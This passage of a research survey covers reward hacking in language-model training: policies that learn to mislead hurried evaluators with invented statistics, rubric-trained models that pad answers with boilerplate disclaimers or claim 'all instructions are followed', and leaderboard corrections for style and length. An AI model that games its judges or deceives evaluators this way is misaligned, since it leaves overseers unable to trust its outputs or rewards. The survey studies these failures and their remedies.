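| Rise in outputs accepted as correct | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely increased in any of the three settings. The last row covers only the tasks that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were. With the specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

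Persuasion explains only part of that rise in errors. With the specific reward model, evaluators' error rate rose by 15.6 points but their acceptance rate rose by only 6.0. If accuracy stayed the same, then per hundred answers, evaluators must have accepted about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more right ones. Training seems to have made this policy's answers both more convincing and harder to judge in general.

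The policies that Wen and colleagues studied could mislead people without claiming more confidence. Before training, the question-answering model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it invented plausible statistics, picked out helpful quotations and kept its argument consistent. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, but were better at passing the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

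In a control run, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead. Accuracy improved and the policy's wrong outputs misled people far less often, which shows that the reward mattered. Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, because they spent at least as long on the trained policies' outputs as on the earlier ones.

The people misled were evaluators working to a time limit, not people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They couldn't read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Someone with more time or expertise might do better, and the trained models were small by today's standards. But hurried judgments are common in preference data, and training against a model trained on such judgments produced answers that exploited the same weakness in new evaluators.

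### Rewarding calibration

The most direct remedy is to reward a policy for stating the right confidence. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the policy states a confidence $s$. The *Brier score* penalises the squared difference between $s$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

$$-\big[p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2\big]$$

Suppose a model states confidence $s$ in an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct, and its reward is the negative squared difference between $s$ and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $s$ is $2(p-s)$, so the expected reward is highest when $s = p$. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of −0.21 if it states 70% confidence and −0.30 if it states 100%. This reward requires an answer key, which most tasks given to a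 model judge lack.

Leng and colleagues used the reward model's own verdict in place of a key. Their first method, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each preference pair with random confidence scores attached. It trains the model to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one. Their second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

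$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ ranges from 0 to 1. A stated confidence of 90% adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores 1 above the average, and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 below.

The Brier score rewards honest intermediate values, but this adjustment is linear in $s$. A policy therefore earns the most by claiming 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average. The KL penalty and a short training run may keep the policy away from these extremes.

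Both methods reduced overconfidence. On the CommonsenseQA test in the table above, Llama's calibration error was 17.3 points with ordinary PPO, 12.1 with PPO-M and 4.6 with PPO-C. Both methods also slightly improved accuracy, and scores on Arena-Hard fell by less than one point. But AUROC was 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C, no better than before. The methods mostly lowered the policy's confidence towards its average accuracy, and did little to make it less confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

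A version for DPO did better on that count. Leng and colleagues took a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO and trained it further on the pairs with confidence scores. For comparison, they also continued ordinary DPO on the same data without the confidence part of the objective. On GSM8K with reasoning, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO model | 57.2% | 41.8 | 0.53 |
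| More ordinary DPO | 59.9% | 34.6 | 0.60 |
| DPO with confidence pairs | 61.6% | 18.9 | 0.72 |

The confidence pairs didn't improve calibration on every dataset. On SciQ, a set of science questions, they raised calibration error from 8.5 to 9.7 points when the model answered directly, while further training with ordinary DPO lowered it to 1.5.

In all these methods, the policy's confidence is trained to match what labellers or a reward model approve of. If the reward model gives a high score to a false answer, it will also reward the policy for expressing high confidence in it. The tests also measure only the confidence score that the policy gives when asked, so they don't show whether its ordinary prose became more cautious.

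*One Bias After Another* tested a correction for reward models' bias against hedged answers that needs no retraining. It finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removes it before the model computes a score. The corrected models accepted correct but hedged answers more often. They also preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where they had ranked them incorrectly. This suggests that the reward models already held some information about their own uncertainty, which a general bias against hedging had hidden. However, the experiment scored fixed answers, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from the corrected scores.

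### A rule against praise, and its side effect

Rules against empty language can also discourage useful caution. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained its K2 model on tasks without an answer key. The model compared pairs of its own answers using several rubrics. To prevent reward hacking, two rules barred answers from opening with a compliment such as "Good question!" and from explaining why they were good or how well they had met the request. A more general rubric also discouraged flattery and asked for a single, clear answer whenever the user expected a choice.

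According to the report, this system may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. This is because its rules discourage disclaimers and hedges, such as "I might be wrong", and its demand for one clear answer can count against a cautious reply that weighs several views. As a result, the model "may occasionally overstate certainty".

Moonshot presents this as a possible side effect, not a measured one. The two rules as printed mention only praise and self-justification, so it's unclear whether another rule covered hedging or the model applied the second rule broadly. Moonshot also updated K2's judging ability using tasks with checkable answers, which might have made it less willing to reward confident mistakes. But these tasks have definite answers, so they offer little practice in judging when a question deserves an uncertain one.

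## Do written grading rubrics solve the problem?

Written rubrics partly solve the problem. They replace a judge's overall impression with a list of criteria that people can read and correct, and some policies trained this way write better. But policies have also learned to meet more criteria by covering more topics and adding disclaimers, even when the extra text makes the answer worse. The clearest examples are in medicine. Stronger judges and better-designed rubrics reduce this damage but don't eliminate it.

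### Why rubrics seemed promising

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) argue that rubrics, unlike a single overall score, let people see why an answer scored well and choose which qualities to reward. A narrow question also leaves less room for the judge's taste. For example, bold type shouldn't affect a judgment of whether an answer states a dose.

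Rubrics can target style directly. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 examples, using more than 10,000 rubrics. Its average score on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. One rubric favoured plain, restrained storytelling and penalised artificial or preachy language. The trained model's writing was less formulaic but not always plain. When asked when it had felt most alive, it invented a trek through the Alps and described its body as "a symphony of ache". The original model had answered that it has no such experiences.

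The best-known rubrics in medicine belong to HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations that 262 doctors helped create, and 48,562 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model's verdicts agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agree with one another.

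To turn a rubric into a reward, developers usually add up the criteria. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, negative if it describes something to avoid, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. A common formula is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer therefore earns credit for including required content and for leaving out unwanted content. For example, a rubric might grade answers to the question "How do I treat a small burn?" A short answer says to cool the burn under running water and cover it with a clean dressing. A padded answer adds headings, a reminder to consult a doctor, and a tip to spread butter on the burn, which can make the injury worse.

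| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says to cover it with a clean dressing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advises consulting a healthcare professional | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Organises the advice into clear sections | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reward** | | **11/15 = 0.73** | **15/15 = 1.00** |

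The padded answer wins here because no criterion mentions butter, not because the judge made a mistake. A rubric can also fail more simply, when the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met.

### Judges that credit too much

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, measured both failures. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) was the evaluator. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge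 agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

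These estimates are conservative, because a wrong credit counts only if the whole panel rejects it. Part of the rise may not come from exploitation, because the judge's errors make up a larger share of new credit as a policy runs out of criteria it can truly meet. But the medical answers also eventually got worse under the weak judge. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450. Using a larger policy didn't help, as policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in wrong credits under the weak judge.

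Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example by giving a dose when the criterion required the dose and its side effects. In 35%, the answer only implied what the criterion required, and in 29% it made a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

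The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. The researchers found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed while the panel's scores were improving, but stopped narrowing or began to widen under the weak judges. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

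This test also suggests why answers get longer. When the untrained model could see the medical rubrics, the panel gave its answers an average reward of 0.75. After training with the weak judge, the model never got above 0.38 without seeing them. So the model could already write most of what the rubrics required if it was shown which points to include. Without the rubrics, one way to meet them is to mention everything they might contain, which makes answers longer.

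### Rubrics that leave things out

The study's other main finding concerns the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubrics in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It also rated each model from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

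| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A weak judge can't be the main explanation for this reversal, because the same strong models gave both sets of verdicts. However, even without a rubric, the panel's prompt listed conciseness among the qualities to rate and instructed the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions must have counted against the trained policy. Readers who want thoroughness might object to the instructions, but few would accept less accurate medical advice in exchange for it.

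The conflict was milder on HealthBench. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where both methods produced a clear winner, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which reward it for avoiding errors or other faults, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could mislead.

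| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
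| Contains no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The policy improved most on safety disclaimers. A typical criterion requires the answer to tell users to consult a healthcare provider before acting, and one stock sentence can satisfy it on thousands of prompts, whatever the user asked. Yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly during the same training.

Such advice has some value, and for some patients "see a doctor today" is the most important sentence in the answer. Disclaimers carry even more of the weight (18.6%) on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria. But if every answer includes a warning, readers can't use it to tell which cases are urgent. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that boilerplate can satisfy these criteria, but they didn't measure how many of the added disclaimers were boilerplate.

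The evidence for this explanation is correlational. For a given prompt, answers from checkpoints that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of false claims was unrelated to presence-based criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. The researchers didn't retrain a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. The panel's language models may also share blind spots with the training judges, even though they agree well with human graders.

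### The trouble with adding up points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a later experiment that kept the criteria fixed and changed how the reward combined them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B policies on medical rubrics and tested them on two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each prompt. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria agreed by groups of doctors, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

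Training on the usual weighted sum of rubric scores made answers four times as long. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. Under a weighted sum, a policy can skip the hard decision and make up the lost points with easy additions.

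They then trained policies with different ways of combining the criteria:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers capped at half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

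Shorter answers were hardly any better, so length alone wasn't the cause. Grouping the criteria helped more. The policy earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, so isolated additions raise the reward less. Suppose three criteria each have a weight of 2. In a weighted sum, making the policy 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them always adds 0.2 to the expected total. If the three form a group and the policy meets each of the other two 20% of the time, independently, the same improvement adds only $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 6 = 0.024$. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the improvement adds 0.49. The policy therefore gains more by finishing a nearly complete piece of advice than by starting another.

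ProRubric, the researchers' own method, rewrites each group as one description and adds a *failure clause*, a fault that cancels the whole group. In the burn example, a clause against advice that could worsen the injury would catch the advice to use butter. In medicine, having the judge read the original checklist and give one overall score recovered nearly 40% of the loss, even though rubrics were meant to replace overall impressions. ProRubric did no better there. In science, the overall score recovered little and ProRubric did better.

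None of these methods restored appropriateness to its original level. The untrained model's cautious answers contained less, which gave it an advantage on that measure but also made it miss most of the other criteria. ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's because the reward still adds up across groups.

The harm also depends on the task. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy's writing almost every time. The paper does not establish why, but it suggests that policies trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

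### Closing known loopholes

Some policies learn to add text that could persuade the judge to pass them. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the project, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed". In response, the researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean answer without artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other required a complete final sentence.

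In one example, a teacher wanted five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. With the extra criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and stopped, but without them it followed each joke with a note on the requirements the joke met, then repeated and revised the whole set until the text broke off.

He and colleagues report that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples rather than a measured rate. They also trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.73. The full system increased the share of test answers that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. All-or-nothing rewards worked better overall than partial credit, which reached 53.6%. However, the test itself gives no partial credit, and partial credit did better on long conversations.

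Huang and colleagues used a harsher method, a filter that gives a score of zero to any answer that opens by praising the user's question or that praises itself. The policy can't make up the loss elsewhere, as it could with a negative weight. The researchers chose these two habits after examining answers with suspiciously high rewards from early training runs. They report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and made longer training possible, but they give no figures for its effect. Moonshot's rules for Kimi K2 target the same habits, but may also make the model overconfident.

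Self-praise was still a problem in October 2026, when *OPD Before RL* reported that a policy increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric without giving the required derivation or explanation. After 600 steps, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases, so GRPO could not use the scores to favor the best one. The researchers measured how much these claims had inflated the scores by regrading the suspect answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

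When a task has an answer key, developers can give rubric credit only to correct answers. *LongTraceRL* (2026) did this for questions about long documents. The policy scored an average of 59.0 across the test sets, compared with 57.1 when wrong answers could also earn rubric credit. Without the restriction, training pushed the policy towards listing names and other items from the documents. However, most tasks that need a rubric have no answer key.

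### Changing the rubric during training

Rules against known habits don't stop new ones. The planted habits that Wang, Hao and colleagues studied could take hold within 100 training steps. Some developers therefore revise the rubric as the model being trained changes. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes between rewriting a criterion that has a loophole and adding one when a new kind of bad answer appears. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to find such gaps earlier, while a language model is still writing the rubric, because model-written rubrics often omit essential criteria or describe them incompletely.

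*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary reward models. During training, a language model reviews several answers to the same prompt, looks for faults in the higher-scoring ones, and writes negative criteria against them. Its instructions list length inflation, formulaic openings and closings, and templated structure as typical faults. A fault counts only if it definitely makes the answer worse for the reader, which should avoid penalising length and structure that readers need. The reviewing model still has to distinguish these from padding and empty formatting, and it may share the reward model's biases.

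*Rubric Dropout*, an August 2026 study by Yang, Guo and colleagues, uses an existing rubric but removes a random share of its criteria at each training step before calculating the reward. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare those answers fairly. A stock format that satisfies "well organised" earns credit for it only on the steps that include that criterion. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it adds noise, mostly to answers whose lead depends on a single criterion.

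Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested them on the hard part of HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the separate evaluator. These are its scores for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late in training | Science, best score | Science, late in training |
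|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600. By then, the policy trained without dropout was writing mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of its science answers hit the length limit. The outputs of the policies trained with dropout stayed more varied and did better on criteria that required substance, such as comparing studies or explaining their limitations.

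Removing 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than removing none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers worked even worse, perhaps because it strengthened the incentives the policy was already exploiting.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%. This version added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science at the largest model size.

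The gains in medicine are small, and nearly every result comes from a single training run. Dropout also slowed the decline more than it raised the peak. In both fields, the best checkpoint without dropout beat the late-training average with it, so developers with a separate evaluator might gain more by stopping early. The evaluator in these tests also graded with rubrics, so the scores don't show whether readers without a rubric would prefer the answers. Removing criteria at random also can't penalise a mistake that no criterion mentions, such as the butter on the burn.

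## How can an evaluation separate style from content?

An evaluation can estimate how much a feature such as length helps an answer win, then recalculate the results as if competing answers matched on that feature. This adjustment greatly reduces the advantage of padding, and Chatbot Arena's main ranking now uses it by default. It doesn't fully separate style from content, because longer answers often contain more of what readers want and the adjustment covers only the features someone chose to measure.

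### Length control on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval originally made no correction for length, because people in its data also favoured longer answers. Once developers began competing on the benchmark, its judge's preference for length proved far more exploitable than people's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo.

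For each prompt $x$, AlpacaEval's judge gives the probability that the answer from the model under test, $z_m$, is better than the baseline's answer, $z_b$. The correction fits a logistic regression that predicts this probability from three terms:

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

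- The *model* term is the model's general lead over the baseline, whatever the prompt or the length.
- The *length* term depends on the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model follow length. The tanh function makes the effect level off: a lead of one standard deviation gives 0.76, a lead of two gives 0.96, and no lead can give more than 1.
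- The *instruction* term allows for some prompts being harder than others. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and $\psi$ lets models differ in how much that difficulty matters. This term stays in the final score, and including it makes the other estimates more precise.

To get the controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts.

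Suppose the model term is −0.2, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with $\phi = 0.6$. The length term is $0.6 \times \tanh(1) = 0.46$, so the terms add up to 0.26 and the raw win rate is 56%. Without the length term, the total is −0.2 and the controlled win rate is 45%. The regression therefore attributes the model's apparent lead over the baseline to length.

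The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 45% into 55%. The researchers estimate the difficulty of the prompts once and then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

### Does length control work?

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

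| | Raw, concise | Raw, ordinary | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, ordinary | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points but its controlled score by only 10. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and less well for Claude 2.1, whose controlled score still rose by 12 points between concise and detailed answers. Some of that rise may be deserved, because a concise answer may leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that the controlled score still depended on the requested length, which alone moved one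 small Llama model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for an improvement was only moderate (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters also like longer answers, and its ranking had no style correction at the time, so the closer match suggests that the model judge gave length more weight than people did.

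The correction reordered the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. An open Mistral model that used DPO training and best-of-16 sampling fell eight. Dubois and colleagues note that open models trained on preferences lost the most, as one would expect if their developers had exploited the judge's preference for length.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compared its regression with two simpler corrections. One takes the average of a model's win rates on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline and on prompts where it wrote less. The other divides the win rate by a function of length. Both scores changed more than the regression's when models were asked to be brief or detailed, and both matched Chatbot Arena slightly less well. AdapAlpaca instead compares answers of similar length. Deliberate attacks can still inflate scores on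 automatic benchmarks, including those that correct for length.

A less obvious weakness is that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model. Suppose a model's answers are always so much longer than the baseline's that the tanh is close to 1 on every prompt. A model term of −0.2 with $\phi = 0.6$ then gives a total of 0.4, as does a model term of 0.4 with $\phi = 0$. The verdicts fit both explanations equally well, but the controlled win rate is 45% under the first and 60% under the second.

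Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, so the fit would favor the second explanation and leave the advantage from length in the model's score. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model's answers vary enough in length, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when they don't.

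### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes can be corrected in the same way. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group then running Chatbot Arena, wanted to know why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how the group added style to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

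Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and the four $z_k$ are the differences between their answers in length, list elements, headers and bold type. Each difference is relative:

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

A 20-token gap therefore produces a much smaller value between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). LMSYS then put the four features on a common scale. The controlled ranking uses only the $\beta$ values.

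AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena uses the same coefficients for all models. Arena can therefore better handle a model that always writes long answers, because it also uses other models' battles to estimate the effect of length. But this assumes that an extra list or 100 extra words helps every model equally.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, far larger than those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold (0.019). Between two otherwise equal answers, one that is a standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time, while one with the same lead in bold would win less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficients for lists and bold roughly tripled, to 0.111 and 0.056. Heavily formatted answers also tend to be long, so the features in the regression pick up some of the effect of those left out.

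Small coefficients still moved some models a long way. These are their ranks with different corrections; models with similar scores can share a rank:

| | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

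The leading model stayed first under every correction. On hard prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh. Part of GPT-4o mini's high rank was therefore associated with how it presented its answers.

### Tone, emojis and loading time

By April 2025, newer models on the Arena seemed more emotionally expressive. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added each answer's tone and number of emojis to the regression. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

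Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for differences between the models, and models that write more positively may also be better in other ways. In the full regression, the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was almost zero (−0.004), consistent with the human votes Zhang and colleagues examined. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask chatbots to insult them and vote for the one that follows the request more fully.

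Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, runs the Showdown ranking inside its chat application. Users occasionally see two answers side by side mid-conversation and choose one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an adjustment for answer length, the amount of Markdown, loading time and whether the user was already talking to one of the models. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After the full adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

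Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate a wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the regression may explain the pattern. One possible explanation is that models that reason before answering are slower and sometimes better. The reasoning versions of Claude did beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone lowered the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and some of that drop may have come from removing credit for better answers.

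OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently use Markdown when Scale AI called them through their API, and Scale AI showed users the raw output. Adjusting for Markdown alone raised o3's rank from ninth to fifth, but also adjusting for length and loading time returned it to ninth.

### How Arena treats style now

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In August 2025, Arena returned its ranking for answers based on web search to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can compare them.

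Arena now uses the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Users in these comparisons favoured the model on the left and any model from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias, to estimate its effect and keep it out of the models' scores.

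### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over style on the Arena concerned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in April 2025. Meta had entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena's operators said this version had been customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta should have made that clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the openly available version of Maverick to the Arena and tightened their rules.

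The experimental version of Maverick was among the models that dropped when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style, emojis and tone. It still came ninth in the example ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, an unadjusted ranking of Arena votes released that July. On Showdown, the ordinary version came last of 13 models before adjustment and 12th afterwards. The two platforms have different users and compare different sets of models, so these positions don't measure the gap between the versions.

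This case shows that developers can also tune a model to the tastes of human voters, and that the resulting score may be a poor guide to the model the public receives. It isn't an example of a policy exploiting a model judge, because Arena's voters are people.

Style control can't correct for how developers choose which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some companies privately tested several versions on the Arena and published only the best scores, and that unequal access to Arena data helped some developers overfit to it. Choosing the best score creates a bias even if all the versions are equally good. If ten such versions have scores with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's facts, including the share of open models on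 the leaderboard (8.8% according to the paper, 40.9% according to Arena).

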